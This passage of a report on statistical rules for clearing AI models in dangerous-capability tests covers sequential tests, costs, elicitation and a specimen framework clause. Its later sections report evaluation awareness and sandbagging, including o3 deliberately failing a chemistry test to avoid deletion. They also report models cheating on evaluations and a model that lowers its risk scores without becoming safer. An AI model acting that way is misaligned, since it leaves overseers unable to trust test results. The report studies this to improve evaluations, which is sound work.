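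Real rules need more attempts than the minimum. The single bet on 1% takes about 43 attempts on average to clear a model whose true rate is 1%, because the account usually ends slightly above 20. But testers don't know the rate in advance. If they spread the stake evenly between 0 and 10%, the average rises to about 55, and with half the stake on 1% it is about 47. Less safe models take more attempts to clear when the stake is spread. The spread bet clears a model that succeeds on exactly 5% of its attempts after about 240 attempts, and one that succeeds on exactly 8% after about 2,070.

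### Compared with a fixed number of attempts

If testers commit to 61 attempts and allow up to 2 successes, they clear the 1% model 98% of the time. The any-stopping rules need fewer attempts on average for this model, but the number is less predictable. With the spread bet, testers clear it at attempt 43 about 65% of the time, but 4.5% of the time they still haven't cleared it after 85.

The fixed test takes 61 attempts for any model, but it is much less likely to clear a model nearer the danger level. It clears a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts only 41% of the time, and one that succeeds on 8% only 12% of the time. Testers would have to plan a much longer test to clear those models as reliably as the 1% model.

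| True success rate | Lowest possible average, any stopping | Number fixed in advance, 98% chance of clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 61 |
| 5% | 179 | about 370 |
| 8% | 1,260 | about 2,800 |

The any-stopping guarantee can take fewer attempts than a fixed test if the model is clearly safe, because testers can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It takes more if testers already know exactly how many attempts they want to make, since the extra attempts are needed only for flexibility they won't use. With either method, testers will have trouble clearing a borderline model on a normal budget.

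Borderline models also make the average number of attempts a poor basis for a budget. A laboratory needs to set a maximum. This doesn't affect the error limit, but it reduces the chance of clearing models that need more attempts.

### Giving up early on dangerous models

Without a lower boundary like the one in Wald's sequential test, a dangerous model will usually use up the whole budget.

*Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) gives Wald's formulas for the average length of this test. With a 5% limit on false clearance and a 2% limit on false alarms, which are about the same error rates as the 61-attempt test has, the formulas give an average of about 40 attempts for a safe model with a 1% success rate and 24 for a dangerous model with a 10% success rate. That is about a third fewer attempts for the safe model and more than half fewer for the dangerous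 one. The formulas ignore overshoot, which matters more for the dangerous model because each success divides the account by ten.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or smaller error rates uses fewer attempts on average for either kind of model. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) describes the gap between this test's average and Wald's theoretical minimum as a measure of how much the overshoot varies.

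The size of the saving depends on the error limits. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, studied an idealised version of Wald's test in which evidence accumulates continuously and so never overshoots the stopping threshold. When both error limits are equal, the test needs between 36% and 75% fewer observations on average than a fixed-length test. The saving is 51% when both limits are 5%, and it grows slowly as they shrink, reaching 70% at about two in ten million. When the limits differ, the saving can almost vanish for whichever kind of model takes longer to test.

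The saving in attempts also shrinks for models that fit neither hypothesis. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) compares Wald's test with a fixed test of 280 tosses in a coin-tossing example. Wald's test averages 138 tosses for a fair coin and 139 for one with the bias it was designed to detect, but 234.5 for a coin halfway between the two. Similarly, a test that compares 1% with 10% saves fewer attempts on a model with a true rate of 4% or 5%.

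In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply Wald's test directly to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They report up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent, close to the saving of a third in the example above.

They also applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The saving is irrelevant for those evaluations because they needed more attempts, which a sequential test would mainly have shown by ending inconclusively.

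### Stopping when the estimate is precise

The British AI Security Institute's optstop tool stops testing once an estimate is precise enough, and doesn't use a danger level. Pilditch explains that after each batch of results, the tool fits a Bayesian model in which every test question has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution shared by its group. This gives a credible interval, a range that under the model has a set probability, 97% by default, of containing the group's average success rate. In the published experiments, testing stopped when the interval was less than 5 percentage points wide. The tool can stop repeating a single question or stop testing the whole group. It also stops if the interval is still too wide but is no longer narrowing noticeably.

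In the nine experiments that gave savings of 57% to 97%, Pilditch ran all of the roughly 2,000 planned trials and recorded where the tool would have stopped, so the shortened and full runs were compared on the same results. On average, the shortened runs gave scores within 0.6 percentage points of the full ones. Savings were 59% to 84% for questions scored as right or wrong, the kind that matters for $t(n)$. They were larger for continuous scores because each one carries more information.

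When the success rate is close to zero, the tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine runs had a rate low enough to trigger this adjustment, so Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the adjustment, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the tool stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. The extra trials are worthwhile if a laboratory wants to know the rate, but the spread bet would usually have cleared this model against a 10% danger level in about 50 trials.

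Testing until the interval is narrow enough can mean running too few trials or too many. An interval from 6.5% to 11.5% is narrow enough to stop testing, but it doesn't settle whether the success rate is above the 10% danger level. A model that succeeds half the time needs about 1,900 independent trials for an interval that narrow, though ten are often enough to confirm that its rate is above 10%.

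Stopping on a Bayesian estimate also doesn't give a guarantee that holds whatever the stopping rule. Pilditch justifies the method by the stopping rule principle, which is that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, not on the reason for stopping. The principle is true, but it concerns averages over the prior, and an error limit has to hold for each dangerous model separately.

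Suppose testers start with a uniform prior, in which every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and clear a model as soon as the posterior probability that its rate is at least 10% falls to 5%. They can then clear a model after 28 attempts with no successes, 45 with one, 60 with two or 75 with three. If the rates of the models they test are uniformly distributed, at most 5% of the models they clear will have a rate of 10% or more, no matter when they stop. But a model with a rate of exactly 10% has an 11% chance of being cleared by attempt 75.

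The choice of prior therefore matters a great deal. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) showed that Bayesian methods can lose their resilience to optional stopping when the prior is a default chosen for convenience, as it is in most applications. The intervals in optstop can also be too narrow even without early stopping. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch states that the tool guarantees the width of the interval, not how often it contains the true value.

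Testers can still use Optstop to decide when to stop if they use a betting rule to decide whether the total at that point clears the model. The betting rule allows stopping for any reason.

### Many attempts at few tasks

All the attempt counts so far assume that each attempt gives fresh evidence. That is true of repeated attempts at one task if the danger level refers only to that task. But a framework's danger level usually refers to a whole class of tasks, such as breaking into company networks, and ten attempts at one task give much less evidence about the class than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

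The usual correction is the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of attempts per task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that the correlation $\rho$ is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would be about as informative. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

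Suppose a model succeeds half the time on 20% of tasks and never on the rest, so its average success rate is 10%. Testers pick five tasks at random and make ten attempts at each. Here $\rho$ is 0.44 and the design effect is 5, so the 50 attempts are equivalent to ten independent ones. If all 50 were independent, the model would have a 0.5% chance of failing every one. Its actual chance is 33%, almost entirely because the testers might pick five tasks it can't do.

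More attempts at those five tasks hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of tasks divided by $\rho$, which is about 11 here. The testers need at least 14 tasks to reduce the chance of a clean record to 5%. With one attempt per task, they need 29 tasks but only 29 attempts in total.

Correlations can be much higher than this. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same items ten times on the VerifyBench benchmark. The correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ones. Rating an answer is more repetitive than attacking a network, so agents may well vary more between attempts, but testers would have to measure that.

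Kaur warns that the effective sample size is only an approximation and shouldn't replace $n$ in an exact formula. If the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution with an average of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, this substitution gives a 24% chance of failing all 50 attempts, while the exact figure is 11%. Kaur recommends reporting a bound that models the correlation directly.

A disclosure about Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, shows how easily counts of prompts and responses get mixed up. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur puts the 95% interval for the rate per prompt at 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its responses was harmful, there could have been anywhere from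 4 to 20 harmful responses. A claim about deployment needs the number of harmful responses, because responses are what users receive.

The any-stopping thresholds have the same weakness, as the earlier two-prompt example showed. Drawing a new task at random for each attempt avoids it.

### Several capabilities

Frameworks cover several dangers, and the number of attempts needed to test for all of them depends on what the developer promises. Suppose the developer releases a model only after clearing it on every capability. A model that is dangerous in cybersecurity can then be released only if the cybersecurity test wrongly clears it, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The other tests can only lower the chance of release, so each test can allow the full 5% chance of error rather than splitting it among them.

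Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, uses the same principle, known as the intersection–union principle, to certify that one system outperforms another on every one of several task mixtures without dividing the error limit among the mixtures.

The developer needs a stricter limit if it wants to say that all its clearances are correct. This matters if it clears capabilities separately, for example by relaxing biological safeguards while keeping the cyber ones. With four capabilities, a model dangerous in all four could have close to a 20% chance of at least one false clearance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally and gives each test 1.25%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction for capability evaluations and another based on Simes's method, which considers the results together and can be less strict.

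Dividing the error limit among capabilities adds fairly few attempts because the number needed depends on the limit's logarithm. For a 1% model, the minimum average rises from 42 attempts per capability to 61 with four capabilities and 74 with ten. Having to test each capability separately adds far more. Hait finds that, in a simple symmetric case with k groups of tasks, a guarantee for each group takes roughly k times as many attempts as a single guarantee for the average. But the single guarantee isn't a real alternative, because an average could hide a dangerous capability among several harmless ones.

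Each added test also adds a chance of a false alarm. If testers use the 61-attempt test for each of ten separate capabilities, a model with a true rate of 1% on each has about a 79% chance of being cleared on all ten.

### A series of model versions

Developers release new versions every few months, and a 5% limit on each version's chance of false clearance doesn't limit the risk over the whole series. If a developer tests 20 dangerous versions and each independently has a 5% chance of false clearance, the developer has a 64% chance of clearing at least one.

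Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* for programs that repeatedly edit themselves. In each round, their method decides whether any proposed edit is a real improvement. Each round has its own error limit, and as long as these limits add up to no more than a set total, the chance of a mistake in any of the rounds stays below that total.

A developer that doesn't know how many versions it will release can give version $r$ a limit of $\alpha/(r(r+1))$. These limits never add up to more than $\alpha$, however many versions there are. With a total of 5%, the first version gets 2.5% and the tenth gets 0.045%. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the minimum average rises to 52 attempts for the first version, 108 for the tenth and 171 for the hundredth. So a guarantee over the developer's whole series of models is practical, though later models need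 more attempts than earlier ones.

Earlier results can reduce the number of extra attempts the guarantee requires. Wang and colleagues predict each new result from the results they already have and bet only on what the prediction misses. A bad prediction makes the test slower but doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as they set the prediction before the round begins. In six recorded runs of a small model rewriting its own instructions, the method reached a decision in every round after using an average of 19.4% of the results, and it made no mistakes. A safety tester could similarly use the previous version's success rate to decide where to place most of the stake. But the tester can't count the previous version's failures as the new model's, because the new model may be more capable.

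### What the attempts cost in money

Prices per attempt vary widely. *SecProbe* (2026), a set of cybersecurity tasks for coding agents, estimates that running 353 tasks once with each combination of nine models and two agent set-ups would cost about $5,000. That is 6,354 attempts at about 79 cents each.

Long attacks cost much more. The British AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, and allows up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6's best run completed 22 steps. It cost about $80 and took about ten hours, according to Bowley (2026), *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, which cites the institute's paper. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* cites a figure of roughly $85 for such a run from the institute's later report.

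An estimate of $12,500 per attempt for Claude Mythos Preview also circulated in 2026. Crosley explains that this is a ceiling, because it prices all 100 million tokens at the output rate of $125 per million, while input costs $25 per million. Bowley notes that Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If Mythos used the same mix of tokens as Opus 4.6, an attempt would cost about $400.

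| True success rate | Minimum average attempts | At $0.79 each | At $85 each | At $400 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | $33 | $3,600 | $17,000 |
| 5% | 179 | $140 | $15,000 | $72,000 |
| 8% | 1,260 | $1,000 | $107,000 | $504,000 |

Even with the multipliers, testing a clearly safe model costs little compared with developing a frontier model. If a developer divides the error limit over four capabilities and is testing the tenth model in a series, the minimum average is about 127 attempts per capability. At $85 per attempt, testing all four capabilities costs about $43,000, not counting the staff who build the tasks and read the transcripts.

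A lower danger level costs more to test. If the framework sets it at 1% and the model's true rate is 0.1%, testing one capability takes at least about 445 attempts on average, which cost about $38,000 at $85 per attempt.

Time may be a tighter constraint than money. If each attempt takes ten hours, 42 attempts run one after another take two and a half weeks, and 1,260 take almost a year and a half. Testers can instead run attempts in parallel and check the total after each batch. This keeps the guarantee but wastes some attempts, because the test can't stop in the middle of a batch. In batches of 100, 1,260 attempts take less than a week.

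Testers could also save money by cutting each attempt short, but they would then measure a different success rate. The British institute, or AISI, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when given a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 10 million. Testers could therefore run many short attempts and still clear a model that succeeds at the same tasks in longer ones.

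## Does a bound on the tested success rate bound the danger?

A bound on the tested success rate bounds the danger only if the test resembles how people will use the model after release. When testers clear a model against a danger level of 10%, the error limit covers the chance that luck misled them about the model's success rate on their tasks, with their prompts and tools. It doesn't cover the possibility that an attacker has better tools, that 10% was too high a danger level, or that users will ask for things the test left out. Repeating the same test doesn't fix any of these problems.

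### Better tools, higher success rate

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much the tools can matter. On CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each, and all of them with several.

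Suppose testers had used the original set-up and picked one of these flaws at random for each attempt. The true success rate in that test is 5%, so the spread bet would have cleared the model against a danger level of 10% after about 240 attempts on average. With 10,000 attempts, the upper bound would have been about 5.4%. Both results are correct for the original set-up, but testers could not have inferred the 71% from either.

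Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out its full ability. For misuse, though, testers only have to get more out of the model than attackers can. Testers may have a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on the dangerous task, but they lose such advantages if someone steals the weights. If the worry is a model acting on its own aims, getting more out of it than human attackers can isn't enough, since the model might use abilities that the testers never found.

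Some developers already use these advantages. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes testing several snapshots from training, as well as a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, and reporting the highest score as an estimate of the model's maximum capability. This is cautious, but the highest score will still be too low if every version gets the same poor prompts.

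A measured success rate can also be too high, because a model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the task or its environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports finding such cheating in all of the British institute's capability evaluations. Counting those attempts as successes leads to false alarms, so testers need to read the transcripts of successes as well as failures.

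### Trying the test on a capable model

Testers can check their procedure with a positive control, a model they know has the capability. If the procedure rarely brings out the capability in that model, failing to find it in a new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

Suppose a new model would succeed 10% of the time with an attacker's prompts and tools, which is exactly the danger level. The table shows what happens if the testers' weaker procedure achieves only part of that success rate.

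| Share of the attacker's success rate that the test brings out | Success rate in the test | Chance of no successes in 29 attempts | Clean attempts needed for a 5% error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 4.7% | 29 |
| Half | 5% | 23% | 59 |
| A quarter | 2.5% | 48% | 119 |
| A tenth | 1% | 75% | 299 |

If testers know the share, they can correct for it by lowering the danger level in the test. They could estimate it by running both the ordinary procedure and a much more intensive one on an older model, but they would have to assume that the share is similar for the new model. A reference model that succeeds nearly every time is less useful for this, because it shows that the procedure isn't broken but not how it would perform on a model that has the capability only weakly.

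Kaur adds that the procedure must fail on safe models. In one illustrative case, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed campaign shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift them that far if the harm rates were 0.1% for dangerous models and 0.05% for safe ones. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Interpreting a failed campaign therefore requires knowing its success rates on both dangerous and safe models. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build reference models, but almost none report how often their procedure succeeds on them.

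It also matters what counts as one attempt. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, basing each on the last reply, has run one campaign in Kaur's terms, not a hundred independent attempts. The betting rule allows prompts to be adapted in this way. But after 90 failures with one line of attack, a dangerous model's chance of success on the next attempt may be far below the danger level, and the error limit then no longer applies.

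### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently once testing ends. If it recognises a test and fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the testers measure a success rate that is too low.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use, and found that frontier models' accuracy was well above chance. The models relied on different clues. On one set of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 more often based its judgement on the task itself despite signs of testing, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated those signs as decisive.

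Whether models act on this knowledge is a separate question. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from a policy research group, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed.

Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 6% of the transcripts from a behavioural audit, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in another alignment evaluation. Both figures come from tests of behaviour, not capability. In a biology capability test, a helpful-only version of Sonnet 5 recognised that it was probably in a red-team exercise and considered giving a superficial answer, but decided against it. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would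 have changed the results.

However, a model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In a long simulated conversation with a dependent user, the tool's output described the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Much later, the model briefly considered in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a test.

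For the same release, Anthropic checked 500 transcripts from biology tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests. A grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. By the rule of three, sandbagging visible to that grader probably affected fewer than 0.6% of the biology attempts and 1% of the cybersecurity attempts. The check can't bound sandbagging that leaves no trace in the transcript.

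Deliberate failures lower the count of successes in proportion to how often the model commits them. If a model that could succeed on 20% of attempts deliberately fails 6% of the attempts it could pass, its measured rate falls only to 18.8%. If it deliberately fails more than half of them, the rate drops below 10% and testers will eventually clear it. If it fails all of them, testers will clear it at attempt 43 under the spread bet, the same as a harmless model. A positive control won't reveal the deliberate failures unless the reference model also fails deliberately.

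More realistic tests may help. Anthropic's measurements of Sonnet 5's internal activity distinguished real coding sessions from fully simulated scenarios, but not from scenarios that its testers had built from real sessions. When the model rated the transcripts itself, however, it could to some extent tell these scenarios from real sessions. For some high-stakes situations, there are also no real sessions to build from. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that ends with a claim restricted to the conditions tested, rather than a capability score.

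### Choosing the danger level

Even a success rate measured with perfect elicitation has to be compared with something before it can show how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's 2023 criterion of one success in ten was a warning that better elicitation could soon raise the rate, not an estimate of how much harm a released model would do.

To connect the danger level to harm, a framework can start from use after release. If it expects people to make $N$ serious attempts at the dangerous task and tolerates $E$ successes on average, then

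$$p_0=\frac{E}{N}.$$

A danger level of 10% would mean accepting 1,000 successes in 10,000 serious attempts. Accepting only one means setting the level at 0.01%. A 5% error limit then requires 29,956 clean attempts by Kaur's count, or about 45,000 with the spread bet. Using the prices quoted earlier, 29,956 attempts would cost about $24,000 at 79 cents each, which is feasible for short tasks, or $2.5 million at $85 each.

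Allowing one success on average is also a weaker limit than it may sound. A model with a success rate of 0.01% has a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts. If the framework wants that chance to be no more than 5%, the danger level falls to about 0.0005%, and testers need about 584,000 attempts without a success to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. For any amount of use, the same 5% limit and 95% confidence require a test with no successes in about 58 times as many attempts as the use it covers.

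The choice of $N$, the number of serious attempts, is a judgment. A billion queries would contain 10,000 serious attempts if one query in 100,000 were serious, but 100,000 if one in 10,000 were. The danger level also depends on how often a success leads to harm. If only one success in 100 does, a framework that tolerates one harmful event in 10,000 attempts can set the danger level at 1%, and 299 attempts without a success are enough. Safeguards that stop 99% of attempts would change the calculation in the same way, but a framework can't count safeguards it would drop once the model is cleared.

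These estimates are hard to make, and a tenfold error in any of them changes the length of the test about tenfold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds, partly because there isn't enough data on the harms that would follow.

Testers can sometimes shorten the test by counting a more common event than the harm itself. For example, a judge that also flags borderline outputs will record a higher rate. If partial successes are 100 times as common as full ones, a danger level of 0.01% for full successes corresponds to 1% for partial ones. This conversion requires evidence for the ratio of 100, which may vary from model to model.

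### Looking beyond the tested queries

After release, each query has its own chance of success. If testers draw queries at random from the mix that real users will send, and try each one once, $t(n)$ applies to the average success rate across that mix. Multiplying that average by the number of queries gives the expected number of successes.

But a short test is likely to miss rare dangerous queries. If one query in 10,000 always succeeds and the rest always fail, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing the dangerous kind, yet a million uses will produce about 100 successes.

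In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a model will behave on untested queries. For each tested query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour, rather than recording a single success or failure. One way to estimate it is to sample many answers to the same query. If one answer in 100 contains dangerous instructions, the elicitation probability is about 1%, even though a single attempt would almost certainly have looked safe.

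They then convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

and keep the ten highest. For each of these, they take the fraction $S(\psi)$ of tested queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the logarithm of this fraction should fall roughly along a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

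The slope $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer. Fitting the line to the ten points and extending it gives a forecast of the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

Suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of 0.1% for the top query in 100 and 1% for the top query in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies $-\ln p$ by two-thirds, so the forecast is 4.6% for the top query in 10,000 and 13% for the top query in 100,000.

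Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, which they call the worst-query risk. They mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer because this takes only a single pass through the model.

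The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was still less than two percentage points.

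They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets a single reply. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one, because small probabilities add up over many queries. Forecasts based on 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

### Why this is a forecast and not a guarantee

A forecast that is usually close could help a developer spot a problem early, but it can't replace an error limit. The guarantee for $t(n)$ follows from the probability of success on each attempt, whereas the forecast also assumes that the line continues beyond the tested queries. The forecast depends on only ten points, which vary with the choice of queries. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates and the effect of differences between tested and real queries to later work.

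Attackers deliberately look for queries that succeed more often than the tested average. If someone finds a query that works half the time and shares it, others will send that query instead of a random one, and their success rate may be far above the average. The danger then depends more on the success rate of the most effective query than on the average across queries.

Ordinary differences between test prompts and real queries matter too. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another public test suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Kaur cautions that this comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. But without some assumption linking the test queries to real ones, a test that finds no harm puts no limit on the harm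 rate in real use, because the harmful queries might be nearly absent from the test and common after release.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the forecast can fail even when test and real queries come from the same source. They separate its error into random noise, curvature in the line that the forecast assumes is straight, and the effect of rare kinds of query that the test missed by chance. The noise usually makes the forecast too high, which is consistent with Jones and colleagues' forecasts being too low only a third of the time. But missing a rare, dangerous kind of query makes the forecast too low.

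In one experiment, a model had instructions never to reveal a password, and 0.32% of the queries were attacks that the researchers had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 queries has a 13% chance of containing at least one of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 queries has a 94% chance. If scores on common queries are a poor guide to scores on rare ones, no method that uses only the common ones can make a good forecast.

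The problem also appeared with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. They then trained the model itself to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and 60 in their two main experiments. They warn that a model trained to lower its risk scores may learn to do so without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply, so testers should also use measurements not used in training.

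Testers can also use importance sampling, choosing queries that are likely to cause failures and then reweighting the results to match normal use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) contrasts direct estimates of this kind, which aim for a precise probability of a particular rare event, with Jones and colleagues' forecasts of when failures will appear at scale. Schwarzer and Niekum note that importance sampling can be accurate but causes many failures during testing, which may itself be dangerous if the failures are severe.

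*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each tested query more efficiently, then uses those estimates to forecast the risk of the worst query in a larger set. Its test used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict results for the other 70%, a much shorter extrapolation than from a laboratory test to millions of users. Simulating deployment has a similar limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method for estimating how often behaviours occur under realistic prompts loses resolution when the behaviours are rare enough.

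Measuring elicitation probabilities for long cyberattacks may cost too much. There is no quick way to calculate the chance that a ten-hour attack succeeds, so testers would have to run the attack repeatedly. At $85 per attempt, a hundred attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $850,000, and a set of 100 tasks would only match the smallest that Jones and colleagues used.

### Too few tests at the dangerous end

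Tasks also differ in how dangerous they are, and a test can underestimate a model's danger by including too few of the most dangerous ones. Bova and colleagues represent this by placing dangers on a scale from 0 to 10. Their estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which any test detects a capability. They assume that tests never detect a capability the model lacks, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

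The detection rate, $r(u)$, describes how well the tests cover each level $u$ of the scale. If the model's true level is $y$ and the danger threshold is $y^*$, the chance that testing fails to show that the model has crossed the threshold is

$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right).$$

Suppose a model is at level 10 and the threshold is at level 5. If the detection rate is 0.5 at every level, testers miss the crossing 8% of the time and underestimate the model's level by 2.0 on average. If the rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because the hardest tests are too expensive to build, testers miss the crossing 41% of the time and underestimate the level by 4.6 on average. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real test suite.

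Good coverage just above the threshold can partly compensate. If the detection rate is 2 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it, testers miss the crossing only 9% of the time, though they still underestimate the model's level by 3.6 on average. But if the threshold is at level 8, where there are few tests, they miss the crossing 82% of the time, and extra attempts at the easier tasks would not change that figure.

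## How could a framework write and enforce such a rule?

A framework could state the rule in about a page. The formula would take one line, and the rest would define an attempt, limit who can change the test, and specify what happens if the result is inconclusive.

### A specimen clause

This clause is an illustration and doesn't come from any developer's framework. It covers a test of whether a model can break into a company's network.

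1. The result decides whether the developer may treat the model as unable to break into a company network without human help.
2. An attempt starts when the model receives a task. It ends when the model submits an answer, has used 100 million tokens or has run for 12 hours. Retries within those limits belong to the same attempt. The model keeps no memory of earlier attempts.
3. Before each attempt, a random draw picks one of the 200 tasks in a sealed pool. Every task is equally likely on every draw, even if an earlier draw picked it.
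4. The testers use a version of the model without safety training, and the prompts, tools and settings they registered before the first attempt.
5. An attempt succeeds if the registered scoring program finds the task's hidden text in the model's answer. An attempt that breaks off for technical reasons counts as a success when the testers decide whether to clear the model, and as a failure when they decide whether to declare it dangerous.
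6. The danger level $p_0$ is 10%, and the error limit $\alpha$ is 5%.
7. The testers may clear the model after any attempt $n$ if its total number of successes is $t(n)$ or lower. They declare it dangerous if the second betting account, which wagers that the success rate is above 10%, reaches 20.
8. The budget is 200 attempts. The testers may stop earlier for any reason.
9. If testing ends without either verdict, the result is unresolved, and the developer applies the same safeguards as for a dangerous model.
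10. The testers keep one count per model, log every attempt before it starts, and publish the totals with the verdict.

The clause uses the spread bet to set $t(n)$, which anyone can calculate in a spreadsheet. If $B_m$ is the number of successes in $m$ independent attempts at a success rate of exactly $p_0$, then

$$t(n)=\max\left\{s:\ \frac{P(B_{n+1}\ge s+1)}{p_0\,(n+1)\,P(B_n=s)}\ge\frac1\alpha\right\}.$$

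The fraction is the balance of the first betting account after $n$ attempts with $s$ successes.

Item 1 comes first because Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to know who will use a result, and whether experts will interpret it, before designing the test. Under item 3, testers return each task to the pool after using it so that the chance of success on the next attempt is always the pool's average. If they removed used tasks instead, that chance could drop below 10% once the easy tasks were gone, and the error limit would no longer apply. The verdict covers only these 200 tasks, so someone still has to argue that they resemble real networks.

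### From the first attempt to a decision

Suppose a developer applies the clause to a new model and runs attempts in batches of ten. The model fails every attempt in the first batch and succeeds once in the second. In the fifth batch, the simulated network crashes six hours into an attempt, and item 5 requires the testers to count that attempt as a success.

| Attempts | Successes counted | Most successes allowed | Balance of the clearing account |
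|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Not possible yet | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1 | Not possible yet | 1.1 |
| 40 | 1 | Not possible yet | 3.4 |
| 50 | 2 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 70 | 2 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 80 | 2 | 1 | 14.3 |
| 90 | 2 | 2 | 29.1 |

The testers clear the model after 90 attempts. This takes just under four days if each batch takes ten hours, and it costs $7,650 at $85 per attempt. Without the crash they would have cleared it after 70 attempts, so the crash added 20 attempts and $1,700. The extra expense is reasonable because it avoids an argument about what would have happened without the crash.

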